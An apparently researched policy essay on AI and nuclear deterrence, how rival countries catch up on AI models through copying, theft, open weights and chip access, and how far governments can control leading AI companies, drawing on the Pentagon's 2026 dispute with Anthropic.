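Fearon objects to arguments that assume a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, because that premise rules out any defence from the start. An AI that could brainwash a country's leaders would defeat its nuclear forces, but the country would then face worse problems than losing its deterrent. Fearon therefore asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

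A state that used AI to threaten a rival's nuclear weapons would struggle if the rival responded. The rival could isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air and hide spare warheads. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Many countermeasures don't require advanced AI. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that states could cover roads with netting to hide their mobile launchers.

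Even against perfect missile defence, a state could deliver nuclear weapons under water or hide them in advance near its rival's cities. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI would detect every attempt to smuggle a bomb.

Randomisation protects a defender even from an opponent that is far better at finding patterns. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, AI lacks the information to predict the choice before the order goes out. Missiles that change course unpredictably create a similar problem for interceptors.

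The other two difficulties concern what the attacker can know. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right, involving sensors, missiles and either people or the machines that replaced them. Small events that nobody can observe would affect the result, and more intelligence would not supply the missing information. The attacker also could not run a realistic test, because a rehearsal against a rival's real submarines or command networks might look like the start of a war. It could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about the rival's secrets. Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and a disarming strike is an extreme example of something it could not practise realistically.

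The reply is weakest on timing. Fearon acknowledges that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that how fast a state responds depends on its politics and organisation. If AI progressed quickly enough, a state that was behind might not know what to defend against until it was too late. Lalwani says a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

But the attacker would also need years to build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, and the work would be hard to hide, while a rival could make some decoys and move its launchers within weeks. Surprise is more plausible in cyber operations, which need little construction. Some of Fearon's countermeasures would also be dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities, for example, could go off by accident or be stolen.

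### Why more sensors may not be enough

In his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist challenges the idea that AI could find every weapon by combining enough data. He draws on theoretical computer science to argue that computers cannot be relied on to lift the "fog of war", however powerful they become. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains two reasons.

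The data may be wrong because sensors break and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst must judge which sources are reliable, and the evidence for that judgment may be unreliable too.

The other reason is the amount of calculation. If a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks twice, an hour apart, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to match the trucks between the two pictures. Computers can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but no known method is fast in every case when three or more must be matched at once, and the number of possibilities grows enormously with each added picture. More data can rule out wrong answers, but the work of combining it can grow faster than the available computing power, and the attacker needs the answer before the trucks move again.

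Lin notes two limits to the argument. It applies to the hardest cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. Approximate answers also take far less computation and are often good enough. An army can do well in an ordinary battle by finding most of the enemy's trucks, but a disarming strike requires finding almost all of them, and the defender can make this harder with decoys. The defender also knows its own forces best and can test its tricks against them in private. Geist therefore expects AI to help the side hiding more than the side searching. On that view, the "fog of war machine" that Hendrycks and colleagues list as a threat to deterrence could also protect it.

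### The arithmetic of destroying every weapon

A simple calculation shows how demanding a disarming strike is. Suppose the defender has n weapons and the attacker has a chance p of destroying each one, independently of the others. Then:

chance that none survives = p^n

| Weapons | Chance of destroying each | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 1 |
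| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 90% | 0.1 |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would fail to destroy them all nearly two times in three. The largest arsenals hold far more than 100 weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025) estimates that there are 12,241 nuclear weapons worldwide, most of which belong to the United States and Russia. But an attacker can destroy many weapons together in a submarine or at an air base, so there are fewer separate targets than weapons.

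Missile defence can considerably improve an attacker's chance of escaping retaliation. If the attacker destroys each weapon with a probability of 99 percent and intercepts 90 percent of those that survive, one weapon in 1,000 gets through, and that chance rises from 37 to 90 percent. But this assumes one warhead per weapon. If the survivor were a submarine with 100 warheads, the same defence would let about ten through.

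The formula also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely if one AI system directs them all. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons if its recognition software works, but there is a 10 percent chance that decoys fool the software and about 50 weapons survive. The chance that none survives then falls from 90 percent to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.905), and better missiles could never raise it above 90 percent.

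A shared weakness on the defender's side has the opposite effect. Suppose all 100 weapons need an order sent over one network, and a cyberattack has a 99 percent chance of blocking it. Each weapon is as likely to be stopped as in the first row of the table, but the chance of stopping all 100 rises from 37 percent to 99 percent. If the attack fails, all 100 can fire.

This is why command systems may be the most promising target for an AI-enabled attacker, and why states avoid relying on one network. Lalwani says the American system has more than 150 parts. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would probably only delay a response, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender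 restored control.

Testing parts of the plan separately would not reliably reveal a shared flaw. An engineer needs about 300 consecutive successful trials of a whole system to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, and a country planning a disarming strike could not run even one such trial.

### Whether a first strike would work

The historical record supports the doubters more, but it does not rule out a temporary weakening of deterrence. Winter-Levy describes research finding that the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces.

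Predictions of perfect surveillance have a poor record. According to Lin, General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, said in 1996 that within the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". That period has passed, yet in the 2026 war, by Ferguson's account, American forces could not find enough of Iran's mobile launchers, although Iran is far weaker than Russia or China. The war is imperfect evidence because the United States did not treat every launcher as a nuclear threat.

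Some scholars take the danger more seriously. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that two leading specialists warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No nuclear power has attempted a disarming strike in that time, but this doesn't settle whether the specialists were right, because a state might be able to carry one out and choose not to.

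Missile defence is the hardest of the three routes. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even if AI made the system ten times cheaper, it would cost about $350 billion and could still fail against a larger attack. This evidence shows that the task is much harder than winning a conventional war, but it cannot show that the task is impossible, because none of it comes from a world with superintelligence.

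### Whether a leader would believe it

A working first-strike capability would give a country little power if no leader trusted it enough to use it or threaten to use it. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 offers some evidence. American generals told President Kennedy that they could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a blockade instead of an air strike. The missiles that might survive were a major concern in the discussion, though he had other reasons too, including fear of a Soviet response elsewhere.

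A president would have no way to check whether an AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely because of this uncertainty and because few political aims would justify the risk. A severe crisis would be more dangerous, since a leader who expected the other side to strike first might accept much worse odds of success.

People also sometimes trust machines too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article, describes periods of hype in which users think a new technology works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. Later, people can come to trust the technology too little. The article acknowledges that there is hardly any direct evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces.

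More accurate weapons might also weaken a leader's moral objections to a disarming strike. Pimpale argues that they would allow much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes the strike succeeds. If even a few weapons survived, retaliation could kill millions of the attacker's own people.

### Whether a rival would fear it

A rival has to plan for what might happen, so it may react to a capability that nobody has. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Russia's behaviour supports this. American missile defence has never been able to stop a full Russian attack, yet Russia developed Poseidon and other new weapons partly because it worried that those defences might improve.

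Pimpale expects similar reactions to begin well before any of the hardware is ready. Rivals might build more warheads, prepare to attack satellites, or target the leader's AI industry, as Katzke and Futerman also warn. They might also adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. This makes a disarming strike harder, because the missiles launch before the attacker can destroy them, but it gives the defender only minutes to discover a false alarm.

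In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to hand such decisions to AI. A state that feared losing its weapons in an attack might want a faster system, which might leave officers less time to question a warning.

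## What narrows a lead: copying, theft, open models and adoption

How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size, both to the leader and to a rival that fears it. Leads in AI models have so far been short. In early December 2026 the best model that anyone could download was Chinese and about three months behind the best American model on sale. American chip controls have limited how much AI China can run, but their effect on the quality of Chinese models is less clear. A lead could last much longer if the leader kept its best models secret and left its research to AI systems, which cannot leave to work for a rival.

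### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what is public about a leader's work. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar reasoning model, R1, the following January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score. News reports had described a reasoning project inside OpenAI about ten months before o1 appeared. Comparing those ten months with DeepSeek's 130 days, knowing that the approach worked may have saved DeepSeek roughly half a year. The estimate is rough because DeepSeek could have started before o1 was announced.

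Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, copies skills as well as ideas. The follower asks the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In congressional testimony, Mahmood (2026) said that Chinese developers had opened fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale, and that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of it. The training can be very quick. In a 2025 academic experiment called s1, researchers taught an open-weight model to reason better in 26 minutes on 16 chips, using 1,000 questions and a Google model's worked answers, though the model they started with was already good. Distillation can save months of post-training work, but only after the leader has released something to copy.

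Anyone who uses an open-weight model avoids having to train one. By Raschka's count, several of the best-known open-weight models came out two to six months after a closed model reached the same score. A country with no AI laboratory can therefore run a model only months behind the best if it has the chips.

Stealing a model's weights could erase a lead in a day. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. The thief would have the finished model but not necessarily the knowledge to train its successor. Stolen designs save less time, because the thief still has to build what they describe. Historians commonly estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by one or two years.

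People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them. The engineer Liang Mong-song worked for TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in 2017. Three years later he wrote that SMIC had developed five generations of chip technology in that time, a task that would normally take a decade or more. He was defending his own record, but SMIC did progress quickly. The effect could be even faster in AI, because one researcher can remember which of a hundred expensive experiments worked.

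Physical products take longest to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of chip-printing machine. It produced the right kind of light but had not made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. If China does it in five, copying will have saved it 13 years but still left it without the machine for those five.

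### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models also give the leader access to the follower's technology. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, both under Republican chairs, reported on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

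IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the committees' figures on companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers, so sales figures don't capture this kind of adoption.

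The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take about six months. The difficulty of switching gives Beijing limited leverage in a crisis, because a downloaded model keeps working on American servers whatever China does. A cut-off would only deprive users of future versions. Eleven days after the report, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

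### How far behind the followers are

Raschka used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Ergo had 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other methods mostly give longer lags. On Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only cyber skills. The online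 essay *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, general index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, on another index, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
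| UK AISI | Cyber skills, two Chinese open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The choice of model also matters, since CAISI tested one company's model, while Raschka used whichever model was best.

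The gap between public and private benchmarks is more troubling. Developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident, which private questions prevent. If followers tune or train on public questions more than leaders do, the popular indexes may understate the true lag by about four months.

Skills also spread unevenly. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. British and American government testers then gave it ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, using 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests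 distillation may be a reason. A model trained on a rival's answers may do well on ordinary questions without learning to work through a long, hard problem.

That weakness did not last long. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test where its predecessor had scored 33 percent, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The House committees also cite an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Zhipu's model is still six to seven months behind on Barry's broader index, so the committees may be generalising from one skill.

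Extrapolating from the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models is risky. In Mozilla's data, the task length that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But a follower that depends on copying should slow down as it runs out of things to copy, and so far new closed models have kept reopening the gap.

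Only a few countries besides the United States and China have advanced AI models. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) cites a Microsoft finding that only seven countries have a model among the world's top 200. Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, was 11 months behind the United States.

### Whether chip controls have worked

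The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. It loosened them in December 2025 by approving exports of Nvidia's second-most-advanced chip, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

The controls have probably done much to limit China's computing power, which is a fifth to a ninth of America's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese companies still train almost all their AI models on American hardware, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Some of the chips predate the rules, some are weaker versions that Nvidia designed to comply with them, some sit in data centres abroad, and others were smuggled. In April 2026 a House committee accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling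 networks" (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*).

The evidence on model quality is weaker. After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese models are only months behind. Critics take this as proof that the controls failed, but nobody knows how good those models would be if China could buy every chip it wanted. If research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, and followers can copy, even a large shortage of chips would produce only a small gap in model quality.

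The trend does not settle the argument either, because the findings point in different directions. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber skills, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had since narrowed, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that the overall gap was smallest in January 2025. The export controls may also speed up China's progress in the long run, since they guarantee Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The strongest argument for the controls is that they limit how many AI workers China can run, which would matter more as AI became more capable.

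### Other ways to slow diffusion

If a company withholds a model, by choice or on government orders, rivals cannot distil it or study how it behaves. Going by the House committees' example, withholding Mythos Preview kept its ability to build attacks from becoming widely available for about five months. That gave defenders useful time to fix flaws, but it is short compared with most military programmes.

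Better security would make models harder to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of protection, the highest of which would withstand a determined effort by the most capable states. According to the report, no company could reach that level at the time without help from national security agencies. Even perfect security would not preserve a lead if another laboratory published an equally good model.

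On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft would therefore not affect today's open-weight models, but Beijing could use it to hold back future ones. If Chinese models took the lead, foreign users could lose their cheapest source of advanced AI when it was most valuable.

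### Ding's case for adoption over invention

A country that copies a technology may still fail to use it well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that use matters more for the balance of power than possession. He thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. In his account, the country that spreads them most widely grows faster for a long time, even if another country invented them. This differs from the usual view that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and taking the profits before others catch up.

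Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. Ding considers Britain's many mechanics, who could install and adapt machines in all sorts of workshops, more important than its dominance in cotton. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the largest industrial power. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American companies adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers.

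In all three cases, the advantage came from a large supply of people with ordinary technical skills, which an elite laboratory cannot provide. However, three cases are few, and the winners differed from the losers in other ways. For example, the United States had a far larger home market than Germany.

### The "Great Divergence" evidence

Historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the "Great Divergence". The Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI will cause a second one, and compares countries by AI investment, model performance and adoption. It ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. The council works for a president who has declared that America will win the AI race, but most of its data come from outside the government.

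AI investment is highly concentrated. American private investment was $109 billion in 2024, about 12 times China's $9 billion. But much of China's money comes from the state, and adding its estimated public spending of $56 billion in 2025 would cut the ratio to less than two. Countries are much closer in performance, with the best models from seven of them within 11 months of one another.

Use of AI is spread even more widely. The United States accounts for 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT, less than its share of world output, while Israel and Singapore use Claude most per person. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent. If Ding is right that use determines who gains, these figures suggest a gap between poor countries and everyone else more than an American lead over the rest of the world.

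They are a poor guide to the contest with China, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot there. The council's section on adoption also opens with America's share of computing power, which measures capacity, not use. Adoption is hard to measure even within one country. In one survey, 78 percent of organisations said they used AI in 2024, but the US Census Bureau found that only about 10 percent of American firms were using it to produce goods and services in September 2025. Ding's theory is mainly about use in production.

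The Chinese government seems to share Ding's priorities. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use rather than achieve AGI. A government plan from August 2025 sets a target of more than 90 percent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that free models and low prices have sped up the adoption of Chinese AI worldwide, and that China's open approach reinforces its strength in industry. Ding is more doubtful about China, which has tended to score much better on research than on spreading new technology through its economy.

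Ding's theory might not hold after AGI. It depends on the slow work of training people to use a new technology, and AGI could do much of that work itself, for instance by rewriting a company's software and advising its staff. Adoption would then depend more on chips, robots and permission than on engineering schools. The theory also explains shifts in economic power over decades, so it offers little guidance about a cyber weapon that works for six months. The council leaves AGI out of its analysis because, it argues, AI that can do every human task would bring explosive growth and a very different world.

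### Secret models and researchers who cannot be bribed

Almost every way that AI capability spreads to followers depends on the leader employing people, publishing its work or selling products. The measured lags all compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader's public models, and the leader uses each model internally for six months before releasing it. The real lag is then nine months. If capability doubled every year, the leader would be about 1.7 times as capable as the follower, but outsiders would see a ratio of only 1.2. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 512 times as capable, and outsiders would see a ratio of 8.

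The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that revenue will determine who can keep investing, and that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that kept its models secret and sold nothing would lose both the revenue and the feedback. It could sell an older model and keep the best one for research, but it would then learn less about how the best one performs in real work.

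Automated research would also stop ideas from spreading through human researchers who quit, join rivals or talk about their work at conferences. The copying that Davidson expects from followers would then depend mainly on what they could learn from the leader's products and how well their own AI could rediscover the rest.

Espionage would remain possible and become more valuable. A spy who steals today's best model gets a product that will be out of date within months. If the model could also do AI research, stealing the same terabyte of data would give a rival the equivalent of the leader's entire research staff, and with enough chips the rival could have thousands of copies working the next day.

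## Firms and states: who controls the most advanced AI

The most capable AI models belong to a handful of companies, and governments mostly pay to use them as other customers do. These companies know more about their unreleased systems than any government does, and few states can raise as much money. But each company is subject to some government's laws. In 2026 the United States used its laws against Anthropic twice, first to shut the company out of military work and then to make it withdraw its two most advanced models. The government could stop Anthropic from supplying AI, but it did not make the company supply AI on terms the company had refused. A company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would be harder to control, and a small group that controlled both that AI and the government might face no check.

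### What each side holds

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed how large a leading AI company's financial resources can be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and was valued at $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

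Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, more than it has raised, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion falls due within a year (AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the stated commitments. The contracts reserve computing power that rivals also want, but they leave the company dependent on fast growth and willing investors. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million came mainly from expensive short-term computing contracts.

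A large state is still far richer. The US government collects about $5 trillion a year, so it takes in as much as Anthropic's quarterly revenue in little more than a day. But it spends very little of this on developing AI. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly a thirtieth of American private investment in AI the year before.

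The companies' main advantage over governments is knowledge. Their staff build and test the models, so officials may not learn of a dangerous new ability until a company tells them. But the companies' reliance on foreign staff is a weakness, because a government can bar those employees from the models they work on, as the US government did in June 2026. The United States attracts many of the best researchers from abroad, and China trains close to half of the world's top tier, according to Segal.

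States also have courts, police, armies and the power to tax. They decide who may export a model, build a power station or connect a data centre to the grid. Small states have much less leverage, because a company can leave. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Companies could hardly do that to the country where they keep their headquarters and most of their chips.

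### One company against the world

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson considers a company doing so less likely but "strikingly plausible".

In one scenario, a company is the first to automate AI research, and rapid improvements in its algorithms put it far ahead. It then buys most of the world's AI chips, either because investors prefer it or because it can do more with each chip. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. For months or years it has a monopoly on advanced AI and produces nearly all the world's cognitive work, adjusted for quality.

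To produce more than half of the world's output, the company would also need machines, factories and mines. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Even $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would not buy a majority of it before the monopoly ended. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine more months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month:

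$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

The table shows how much depends on the doubling time. It assumes that the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (the scenario) | $512 trillion | Just under 9 months |
| 4 months (Binder's most speculative estimate) | $4.8 trillion | Almost 3 years |
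| 1 year (Davidson's estimate for the period after AGI) | $1.7 trillion | More than 8 years |

Monthly doubling is the weakest assumption. It would require a whole industrial system, including mines and power stations, to reproduce itself faster than rats do. Davidson originally said he would bet against this happening immediately after AGI.

He later added a note saying that he had started from the wrong kind of AI. The company would begin its industrial expansion after a software intelligence explosion, when its systems would be far more capable than AGI and might design machines that copy themselves much faster. The change makes the scenario more coherent, because the same event would produce both the monopoly and the better machines. But it does not show that monthly doubling is physically possible, and the company would still need time to build the first of these machines.

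The starting sum matters much less. Anthropic's liquid funds in September and the money from its share sale add up to about $228 billion, under a quarter of what Davidson assumes. Starting with that amount would delay the company by only about two months if capital doubled every month, but by more than two years if it doubled every year. The company could also sell AI services and use the income to buy materials and hire workers.

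One advantage a company has over a country in keeping an AI lead is that it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a government would have to stop competing firms from making such sales.

But the scenario also depends on the government not intervening. Davidson expects the company to lobby, fight antitrust cases in court and make officials too reliant on its services to risk disrupting them, though he recognises that the government would have very strong reasons to step in, since the company could use its factories to make weapons. The company could not hide trillions of dollars' worth of construction, which would need land, electricity and permits, although it might keep a better algorithm secret for months.

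### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the armed forces may use AI made it clearer how far a government can go in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

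Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

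The court pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. In August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. A month later another court upheld a separate designation that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The judges split two to one, and Anthropic was considering a further challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Together, the rulings let the Pentagon refuse to use Claude but do not let it punish Anthropic across the rest of its business.

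Each side had less control than its public statements suggested. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so losing it did little direct harm. The ban on dealing with contractors was far more dangerous to the company, and that was the part the first court found unlawful. The Pentagon also could not drop Claude at once. It allowed up to 180 days for removal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), and Segal notes that American forces were using Claude in the war on Iran during the dispute.

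Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract with the Pentagon, but once it signed, it could not enforce the contract's restrictions. It could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model, and it had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

The outcome depended in large part on competition between AI companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever have a veto. If Anthropic had been the only company with advanced AI, as in Davidson's scenario, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, go without advanced AI, or try to take control of the company.

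### The June 2026 withdrawal

Export controls gave the government a much faster tool. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

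Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic didn't think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied the same day. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, though through a transparent process set out in law.

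Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the directive's probable legal basis as a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never applied one to every foreigner in the world. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that none needed to.

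The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as DW reports. OpenAI had already confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). It may have agreed partly because it had just seen the controls imposed on a competitor.

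The administration has since made these improvised measures more regular. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers because it is not public. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

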